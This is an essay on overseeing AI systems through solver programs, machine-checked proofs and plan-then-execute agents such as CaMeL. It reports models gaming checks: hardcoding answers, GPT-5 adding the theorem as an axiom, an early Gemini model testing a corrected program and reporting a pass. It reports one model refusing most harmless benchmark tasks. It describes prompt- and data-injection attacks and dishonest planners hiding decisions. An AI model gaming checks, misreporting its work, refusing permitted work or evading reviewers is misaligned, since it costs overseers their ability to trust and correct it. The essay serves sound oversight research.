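These results also don't establish deception. Amonkar and colleagues compare hardcoding with reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it, but they didn't test whether any model wrote a program to mislead its reader. The models worked out the answers openly in their traces, which suggests they weren't trying to hide them. A habit, learned in training, of solving whatever problem they are given would also explain the behaviour. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for a related kind of cheating in formal proofs and found no evidence that it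 was systematic when a model wrote the translation and the proof together.

### Warnings and hidden values

Amonkar and colleagues tried telling the model to stop by adding two warnings to the prompts, each with an example of good and bad reasoning. The share of solver-like text fell by about a quarter, and accuracy stayed the same. With one warning, GPT-OSS's hardcoded Meeting Planning programs fell from 40 to 0, but its partly fixed programs on the same problems rose from 11 to 15. With the other, hardcoded programs fell to 1 and partly fixed ones to 7. Many programs no longer printed a finished itinerary but still fixed the order of visits to one the model had chosen in its trace. This is arguably worse for a reviewer, because a fixed order inside a working program is harder to spot than a printed answer.

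Giving a model five problems at once did little better. It cut solver-like text per problem by 62% but shortened the rest of the reasoning by nearly as much, and accuracy fell by about six points.

The researchers succeeded when they withheld the information the model needed to solve the problem. They replaced each value in the question with a placeholder, such as Person1 for a name, T1 for a clock time or D1 for a duration. The model wrote its program using these placeholders, and the real values became available only when the program ran.

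Suppose the model has to find a slot of length D1 for Person1 and Person2 to meet between T3, when work starts, and T5, when it ends. Person1 is free all day, and Person2 has meetings from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The numbering is shuffled, so it doesn't show which time comes first. If T2 is 10:00 and D1 is 30 minutes, the meeting fits between T2 and T4 when T4 is 11:00, but not when T4 is 10:15. The model doesn't have these values, so the only way it can get the answer right is to write a program that compares them when it receives them.

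The researchers tested this with GPT-OSS and Qwen on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, in both Python and Z3. Solver-like text fell by 97%, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. On the same problems, the two warnings had cut it by 32% and 18%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, where accuracy rose from 66% to 82%. Placeholders fixed 28 problems in that group, and for 13 of them the earlier program had taken its answer from the trace. However, Qwen's reasoning grew by 54%. In the longest traces the researchers read, the model considered possible problems with values it couldn't see, such as a meeting that ends at midnight.

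Placeholders are a stronger safeguard than a warning because they don't rely on the model to follow an instruction. A warning changes what the model tends to write, but a model that has the numbers could still solve the problem without showing it. If the numbers are missing, the model can't work out an answer that depends on them, even in reasoning it doesn't write down. Placeholders restrict the information the generator receives, unlike the lender's three-line form, which restricts how much it can pass on.

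### What placeholders can't prevent

The method requires a question whose values can be separated from its structure, so Amonkar and colleagues used it on only two of their four datasets. Renaming Ann, Bob and Cy as Person1, Person2 and Person3 would not make the seating puzzle harder, because the difficulty lies in the rules. Hiding the number of the chair that Cy must avoid would help more, since the answer depends on it. But there are only three chairs, so a model could solve the puzzle for each one and write a program that looks up the result. Clock times are safer because they have too many combinations to work through in advance.

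Someone also has to separate the values from the rest of the question. A short script can do this in a scheduling benchmark, where every question follows a template, but a tenancy dispute described in an email has no template. Another language model could pick out the dates and sums of money, but it might pick out the wrong ones, and people would then have a second opaque translation to check.

Even if the model can't see any input values when it writes the program, the program can treat particular values differently when it runs. A model writing a program for a lender wouldn't know who the next applicant is, so it couldn't insert a decision about that person. It could still write a line that refuses anyone with a certain postcode, because it can know about postcodes from its training, but a reviewer could at least find that line in the program.

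The solver does not correct misreadings of the problem. In one of the calendar problems, Frank does not want to meet on Monday after 9:30. GPT-OSS's trace contains two readings of this, that the meeting must start by 9:30 or that it must end by then, and adopts the stricter one "to be safe". Replacing 9:30 with T7 would hide the time without settling which of the two Frank meant. A line in the program would require the meeting to end by T7, and the solver would enforce it exactly. Someone would have to read that line and ask Frank to find out whether it is right.

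## A proof that a machine can check whoever wrote it

When a program prints the right answer, a reviewer may still have to work out whether the program computed it or copied it from the model's earlier reasoning. A formal proof makes that question irrelevant. Each step is written in a formal language and must follow by a fixed rule from earlier steps or from stated assumptions, called axioms. If every step is valid, the conclusion follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

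Proofs are therefore the best evidence against the strong form of the relocation claim, that a readable structure doesn't reduce the risk. An opaque generator, even a deceptive one, can't make an invalid proof valid. In *Prediction*, a blog post about the future of software, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Kleppmann would choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code.

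### Hard to find, easy to check

A certificate is information that lets anyone confirm an answer with much less work than it took to find. For example, 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding them by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, ending at 83, which gives 83 × 97. Confirming that answer takes one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second, while the search can take years. The check works the same way whether the person who supplied 83 and 97 calculated them or guessed.

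Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, define a sound checker χ by the condition

χ(φ, v, c) = 1 ⇒ v = D(φ).

Here φ is a question in logical form, v is the proposed answer, c is the certificate and D(φ) is the correct answer. The condition means that the checker accepts only correct answers, whichever generator produced v and c. A bad generator can submit certificates that fail, which leaves the user with no answer, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted.

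Some claims need a longer certificate than others. In the seating puzzle from the previous section, Ann must sit to the left of Bob, and Cy can't take chair 1. One valid seating shows that the puzzle has a solution, but not that Ann has chair 1 in every solution. Showing that takes a short proof. Somebody must sit in chair 1. The second rule excludes Cy, and it can't be Bob, because then Ann would have no chair to his left, so it must be Ann. With this proof attached, a reviewer could accept the line `ann = 1` in a program without asking whether the model had copied it from its own earlier answer.

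Many questions that matter for safety have no such certificate, including what will happen if people carry out a plan.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs together with software that checks them. Suppose the lender from the first section wants a proof that an applicant named Mira qualifies for a loan. Without the lines that declare the names, the Lean file could be

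```
axiom income : Stable Mira
axiom debt : LowDebt Mira
axiom rule : ∀ x, Stable x → LowDebt x → Approved x
theorem result : Approved Mira := rule Mira income debt
```

The first two axioms are facts about Mira. The third is part of the lender's rule: for every applicant x, if x has a stable income and low debt, approve x. In the last line, the theorem's statement comes before `:=` and its proof comes after.

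A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proof piece by piece. Since `rule` holds for every applicant, `rule Mira` is the same rule applied to Mira. Adding `income` satisfies its first condition, which leaves "if Mira has low debt, approve Mira". Adding `debt` satisfies the second and leaves `Approved Mira`. This matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the writer had left out `debt`, the low-debt condition would remain and the kernel would reject the proof.

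Real proofs can contain millions of steps, but the kernel checks each one in the same mechanical way. People and models usually have other software fill in the routine steps. That software doesn't have to be reliable either, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

A proof of that length has plenty of room for hidden content. But if nobody reads it and people act only on the kernel's verdict, the proof passes on a single bit, accept or reject, which is even less than the lender's three-line form. The advantage shrinks when a model delivers a program with a proof about it, because people then run it, and the model can choose anything about the program that the proof doesn't cover.

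### True, whether or not anyone understands why

In September 2026, an AI system settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel and exchanging messages, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens of text, which would take a person reading day and night more than 700 years. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

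The generator is very opaque, but nobody has to read those 130 billion tokens to trust the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. The Lean file is public, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can check it without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics.

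The check establishes one exact statement. The official prize problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them settles it. OpenAI proved C and D. In its result, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. That force is part of the theorem, but someone who hears only that "fluids can blow up" could easily miss it.

Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. Two weeks later, Schneider (2026) wrote in *Headlines and inside stories* that the formal check supported the proof's correctness while mathematicians were still working through it. That same week, mathematicians said the solution wasn't teaching them much (Brumfiel, 2026, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*). Five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) had noted that an answer would hardly change practical work such as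 weather prediction. The problem was valuable because solving it could prepare the next advances in the field, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose.

OpenAI published an informal explanation. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, and the forces in it become enormous but almost cancel. This gives a reader some idea of why the theorem is true, but the guarantee that it is true comes from the Lean file, which explains very little by itself.

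People understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before they turned to machine checking. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. According to Anthropic, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a community effort in 2024 to translate the proof into Lean, and one of the company's researchers has since set out to test its language model Claude on the same task. A machine check can add certainty to an argument that specialists have understood for decades.

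A valid proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes a debate over who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on closely related problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The Lean file is valid whether or not that happened. An overseer who wants to know how a model gets its results, or what else it can do, needs evidence beyond the proof.

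### When the model also writes the axioms

The Navier–Stokes problem has had an official statement since 2000, so experts can compare the Lean version with it. Most questions have no such statement, so somebody has to translate them from ordinary language. In the lender's example, the kernel would accept the same four lines if Mira had been out of work for a year, because it can't compare `income` with a payslip.

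Kim and colleagues tested whether language models take advantage of this. They define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation, intended or not, that lets a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 short logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. If they could do neither, they were supposed to answer "uncertain".

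In the one-pass design, a model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. When the models were free to choose their answer, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. The researchers then tried to induce unfaithful translations by asking for a proof of a particular answer, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models reported failure in 40% to 76% of these runs. The researchers also ran each problem twice, asking once for a proof that the conclusion was true and once for a proof that it was false. A faithful translation of consistent premises can't allow both proofs. On the larger of the two problem sets, after the researchers had removed faulty problems, both proofs succeeded in at most four cases per setting.

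They concluded that there was no systematic gaming, though the models sometimes translated unfaithfully. Another language model classified 124 of the wrong proofs, 29 of them as resting on unfaithful translations. The share was 35% with the hint (17 cases) and 16% without it (12 cases). With so few cases, this is weak evidence that pressure to find a proof makes translations worse.

The two-stage design was meant to be safer. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. It then received this file back with the English text and had to replace the placeholder without changing anything else. GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, it had added the conclusion as an axiom. In 12 others, the new axiom led to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. GPT-5 seems to have done this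 mainly as a last resort. On problems where it added axioms in only some runs, those runs averaged 2.06 attempts and the others averaged 1.31.

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the file in the second stage. Its errors were already in the translation it had written in the first.

### A valid proof about Olympic medals

One problem shows both kinds of failure. A premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. Even if those games took place in Tokyo, the conclusion follows logically only with a further rule connecting medals won in a place to medals won at an event there.

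| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise, as translated | The US won the most medals in Tokyo | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics |
| Theorem | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics |
| How the proof works | Adds the theorem as a new axiom | Repeats the premise |
| Lean's verdict | Valid | Valid |
| Model's final answer | Uncertain | True |

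In simplified form, DeepSeek-R1's file contains

```
axiom medals : WonMost US LastOlympics
theorem goal : WonMost US LastOlympics := medals
```

The kernel correctly accepts this, because every statement follows from itself. But the axiom differs from the premise in the problem. The difference between a city and an event can matter, since Tokyo has hosted the summer games twice, and the Soviet Union won the most medals at the first, in 1964. Someone who reads only the Lean file will find nothing wrong with it, because noticing the substitution requires comparing the axiom with the English sentence.

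DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace includes the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", and the model used it anyway. This is poor evidence of deception, however suspicious it looks, because most people would read the sentence the same way. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, added the conclusion as an axiom, and then answered "uncertain" because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate. The correct answer was "true", so a test that scores only answers would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong.

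A simple program can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the files from the two stages, but it would find no difference between DeepSeek-R1's files. The language model that judged the translations also missed DeepSeek-R1's error, along with another in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

Kim and colleagues conclude that separating the stages "relocates unfaithfulness rather than resolving it". That describes their results fairly, but the new location matters a great deal, because a script can reject every file with an extra axiom, whereas finding a mistranslation takes someone who understands both the English and the Lean. The design may also have led GPT-5 to add axioms, because it could not go back and correct its translation. Both models are more than a year old, so the rates may be out of date, but the reason a mistranslation goes undetected doesn't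 depend on the model and will apply to newer ones too.

### What a software specification leaves out

Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Programmers often look for bugs by fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that turned such tests into proofs. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, the language of another proof assistant, for the project.

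The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they guarantee that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The guarantee is also valuable because attackers commonly use memory errors to take over computers.

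But the specification doesn't cover whether the output is right. Suppose a bug makes a library's signature-checking function accept every digital signature, including forged ones. The function still satisfies the specification because it never crashes. The proofs also apply only to code compiled for one type of chip, RISC-V, in a mathematical model of that chip and of the Linux operating system. Most phones and laptops have other chips and run different compiled code. Keles argues that people should stop talking about "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that have been proved.

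A specification can cover much more than crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which consist of the specifications and a description of how the chip executes machine code. The system accepts a proof only if the kernel checks it against the approved specification.

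The kernel checks 250 lines for every line that people have to trust. Some opacity has certainly moved into the specification, but the specification is far smaller than the proof, and people can study it before they rely on it. Its 26,000 lines would still fill a 520-page book, at 50 lines a page. An AI agent helped to write the specifications under human guidance.

Models can get the specification wrong even when they get the code right. Huang and Deng cite a benchmark called Verus-SpecGym, which found that models often write correct code together with an unfaithful specification. This may sound harmless, but suppose a shop wants software that pays customers the refunds they are owed and never more than the purchase price. A model writes correct code, but its specification requires only that

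refund ≤ purchase price.

The proof is valid and the shop's customers get their money. A bug in a later update sets every refund to zero. Zero is never more than the purchase price, so the new code also satisfies the specification, and the checker can accept a proof for it. The first version's proof offered no protection for the half of the requirement that the model had left out.

A model may also prove something about the wrong program. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a forum post by specialists in formal proof, describes an early version of Google's Gemini model that had to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. The model corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test passed. Proofs about the compiled code that people run prevent this kind of substitution.

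Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Even if Claude writes the proof, someone still has to decide whether it's enough to show that a program doesn't crash. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but the projects above support it.

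### Trusting the checker

All these guarantees also depend on the checker. A compiler is a program that turns readable source code into machine code. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a corrupted compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles a clean copy of the compiler's source code, it adds the same corruption to the new compiler. The back door survives even though neither program's source code shows it. A corrupted compiler could in principle make a proof checker accept false proofs in the same way.

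The usual defence is to check the same proof with several checkers that different people have written and compiled with different tools, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. Proofs about machine code also remove the need to trust the compiler that built the program. But they exclude a back door only if the specification rules it out. A proof that a login program never crashes, for example, would not exclude a back door, because the program can let an attacker in without crashing.

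Ordinary bugs are a more likely problem than Thompson's attack. The forum post on theorem proving counts 74 resolved and 9 unresolved reports of ways to prove a contradiction in Agda, another proof assistant. Training that rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts also rewards finding such bugs. A commenter on the post notes that Lean can run arbitrary code while it processes a file, but says they know of no holes in the kernel. Lean's developers now offer a tool, comparator, that checks a submitted proof against a separate, trusted copy of the theorem and a list of permitted axioms. It would reject GPT-5's added axioms, but it would accept DeepSeek-R1's medal proof if the trusted copy contained the same mistranslation.

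Huang and Deng found that a language model can misstate even a sound verdict when putting it into words for the user. A system can avoid this by printing the verdict mechanically.

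## A software agent that must commit to a written plan before acting

A software agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, file storage and a web browser to carry out a user's request. It acts directly, whereas a person can still decide what to do with a solver's answer or a checked proof. Most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so there is no complete plan to read beforehand. A plan-then-execute agent writes out its steps first, and other software carries them out.

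The best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, defends against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The agent receives the user's request and the outsider's text as a single stream. Willison (2025) notes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody has a reliable way to make a language model follow the user's instructions and ignore the outsider's. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoided this problem by keeping the outsider's text away from the model that chooses the steps.

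### Sending Bob a document

In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. One language model, the planner, sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, the program could be

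```
notes = latest_meeting_notes()
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
title = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
file = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

A custom interpreter runs these lines in order. Each `extract` line calls another language model, which reads the notes and returns a value. This quarantined model has no tools, so it can't send or fetch anything itself, and the planner never receives the returned value.

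| Part of the task | What determines it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The five steps and their order | The planner | Before anything reads the notes |
| The two questions about the notes | The planner | Before anything reads the notes |
| Bob's address and the document's title | The quarantined model | While the program runs |
| Whether the email may go out | Rules set by the user or company | Just before sending |

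The planner is the generator, its program is the structure, and the interpreter is the executor. The interpreter, unlike a solver or a proof checker, passes part of the work back to a neural network.

In 2023, Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the split alone doesn't prevent text in the notes from leading the quarantined model to return a stranger's address. The program would then run exactly as written and send the document to the stranger. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their labels. The address comes from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A rule might allow the email only if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise have the interpreter ask the user.

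### What untrusted text can and can't change

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. So text in a document can't add a tool call or a branch to the plan.

Data the agent reads can still influence the values passed to the plan's existing steps and determine which of its existing branches runs. If the planner had added a condition that sends Bob a link instead of the file when the notes mark the meeting as confidential, anyone who could edit the notes could choose which one Bob received.

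The rules on data are supposed to limit this influence, but how well they work depends on how strict they are. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that planting false data rather than instructions still succeeded in 23.1% of tests under CaMeL's normal rules, but in none under strict rules that also track how untrusted data affects the choice of branch.

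The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents in which one agent put a summary of database records into its message to another. The receiving agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request, including the text from the database. Each agent kept to its own plan, but the system took a step the user had never asked for. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the data never reaches the receiving planner.

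### The cost in tasks and tokens

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software, and 629 test cases that combine such tasks with attacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that an undefended agent completed 82.7% of the ordinary tasks, and that 47.0% of the attacks on it succeeded. It also reports that fewer attacks succeeded with CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks. Both papers promote rival defences, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

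Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They gave every agent CaMeL's separation of planning from data, but no rules on where data may go.

| Model | Successful attacks, without CaMeL | Successful attacks, with CaMeL | Tasks completed, without CaMeL | Tasks completed, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
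| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the gap between agents, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. Fable 5's completion rates are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembled an attack. Excluding the refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

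CaMeL lowers GPT-5.5's benchmark score by 13 points, compared with 40 for GPT-4.1. It also adds less protection for GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, because these attacks no longer work on that model even without CaMeL. The design still isn't redundant, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out.

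Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the notes give Bob's surname but no address, an ordinary agent can look him up in the contacts list. A CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner already wrote a branch for that case. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper in which 11 researchers deliberately accept this kind of loss and recommend designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

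Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for such agents and tests it on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent had solved, the protected version solved 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The protected version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, a related Microsoft design that consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

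### What a plan shows an overseer

The program for Bob's document shows that the agent can send at most one email with one attachment and can't delete anything. An overseer of an ordinary agent has no list of such limits before the agent starts work.

Software can also check the list. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates a CaMeL program into a model of every path it could take and tests each path against formal rules before any tool runs. In one example, a security team requires approval before any computer is cut off from the network. If a path breaks this rule, the checker returns that path and the planner revises the program. The check can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops, and it can cover only what the rules specify. CaMeLoT can also have a language model derive rules from the user's request, but people must then check that translation too.

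A plan does not show why the planner chose its steps, or whether the planner understood the request. If Bob asked for one document in the meeting and the user has since promised him a newer one, the program above will send the wrong file without breaking any rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that data-flow rules can't guarantee safety against a model's misinterpretations. A plan can also rest on unstated premises. One of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

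Some steps also hide a decision inside a call to another model. A planner could write

```
supplier = extract("the best supplier for us", offers)
place_order(supplier)
```

The interpreter would follow both lines exactly, but the quarantined model would choose the supplier entirely internally. The program that only printed "8" had the same weakness. A designer can limit calls to the quarantined model to yes/no answers, as Foerster and colleagues do when a plan has to choose a branch. Each call then returns one bit, but the reader still doesn't know how the model will arrive at it.

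The effect of a step can also depend on the state of the world when it runs. `send_email` does much the same thing every time, but Foerster and colleagues note that a click at given screen coordinates could log in, delete data or open a malicious website. Their desktop plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for AgentDojo. About half of each desktop plan was fallbacks that didn't run on a given occasion, so a reviewer has about four times as much to read and learns less from each line.

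Even a sensible step can return the wrong data. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents request data for one machine or date range, receive data for a similar one, and continue because the program had no line to check for a mismatch.

### When the plan changes

A user's approval of a plan applies only as long as the plan stays the same. Suppose the user approves the program for Bob, but `fetch_document` finds no file with that title. If the planner then writes a new program that searches the user's private folders, the earlier approval doesn't cover the new program.

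A planner that reads the notes to find out what went wrong will probably write a better plan, but anything else in the notes can also influence it. FIDES allows the planner to read them, but once it has read untrusted data, the system treats its later decisions as untrusted, and a person must approve any consequential action that follows. Retrying can leak information even if the planner reads nothing, because whether an attempt fails may depend on private data. Peters-Gill and colleagues left retries out of multi-CaMeL, so it avoids this leak.

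Agents without a strict interpreter often change course without new approval. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which frequently departed from the plans they were given. Asking the user to approve every revised plan would close this gap, but the user would have more approvals to give.

### A planner with bad aims

All these designs assume that the planner can be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues list the user, the planner and the tools as trusted, and Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) leaves the planner's correctness out of scope. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only information that the reference agent also leaks.

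Dongol then gives a machine-checked proof that every plan is relatively secure if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, it loses the tools that an injected instruction could call. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction triggers a single call and that the attacker can't time the agent's steps. It covers even a plan that begins by mailing the user's private files to a stranger, because the reference agent would mail them too. The theorem is sound, but it only addresses interference by outsiders, so the plan itself can still harm the user.

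Labels can even help a bad planner. CaMeLoT gives the highest level of trust to values that the planner writes into the program, above values from the user's request. This makes sense if the planner is honest and has read nothing untrusted. But a rule that requires only that a recipient's address come from a trusted source will block a stranger's address found in the notes and allow the same address if the planner wrote it. Kolluri and colleagues' rules have a similar exception. They let an agent send data if every recipient may read it, or if the agent decided to send it before any untrusted text reached the planner.

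| Limit | Effect on text in a document | Effect on a planner with bad aims |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never reads documents | Prevents it from adding steps | Doesn't prevent harmful steps |
| Recipients must not come from untrusted data | Blocks a planted address | Doesn't block an address the planner wrote |
| Recipients must be on a list the user controls | Blocks anyone not on it | Blocks anyone not on it |
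| The agent loses its email tool after reading untrusted text | Blocks injected emails | Doesn't block emails sent before the reading |
| The agent has no tool that can delete files | Prevents deletion | Prevents deletion |

Only limits that apply to an action regardless of who chose it still constrain a bad planner. Nikolaou and colleagues similarly note that CaMeL's rules can block some unsafe tool calls even if the plan is corrupt. An overseer who doubts the planner should therefore rely on permissions and on lists that the planner can't edit. These restrict the damage but don't make the planner's choices good.

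CaMeL does limit a dishonest planner, though, because the planner can't see the data, like the models that wrote scheduling programs with placeholders. Any special treatment of a certain name therefore has to appear in the program, where a reviewer could find it. But the planner could instead leave the decision to the quarantined model by asking it a vague question. That should worry an overseer more if both roles use the same model, as they did in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, because the two copies may share the same faults.

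### What people catch when they review plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments. Involving them helped repair imperfect plans and fix errors in execution. But it didn't make their trust match the agent's results, probably because plausible plans misled them when the agent was wrong. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, but a more capable model's mistakes may be at least as plausible.

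At work, many people hardly read the plans. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. This was often reasonable. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, which works when changes are easy to reverse. It wouldn't work for an email to Bob, because a sent email can't be taken back.

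Felder and colleagues also cite a deployed coding system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans it generated, but caution that an approval rate doesn't show how carefully anyone read the plans. Their own tool lists a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts. In a test with 16 developers, people using the tool took longer, and more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it.

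A good display can reveal errors that are hard to see in the result. In a task from *From Review to Reuse* (2026), for example, an agent read a list of existing reviews but didn't use it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. A diagram of the workflow showed that nothing connected the two steps.

People miss other errors even while supervising. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants worked with an agent that operated a computer. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, they and the agent got one of nine attempts wrong on one task, five of ten on another and ten of twelve on the third. Many participants checked only the final result, or looked further only when something in it seemed odd.

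An agent can also use a bad method even when its plan is sound and its result is correct. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used the speeds of a single fly, which by chance were close enough to the group's for the answer to be accepted. The researchers noticed only when they reconstructed what the agent had done. An interpreter that ran the averaging as ordinary code would have prevented the substitution, but one that passed the averaging to another model would not.

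### How approval becomes routine

Many agents ask for permission again before each risky action. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as they usually do when an agent presents a plan.

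*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

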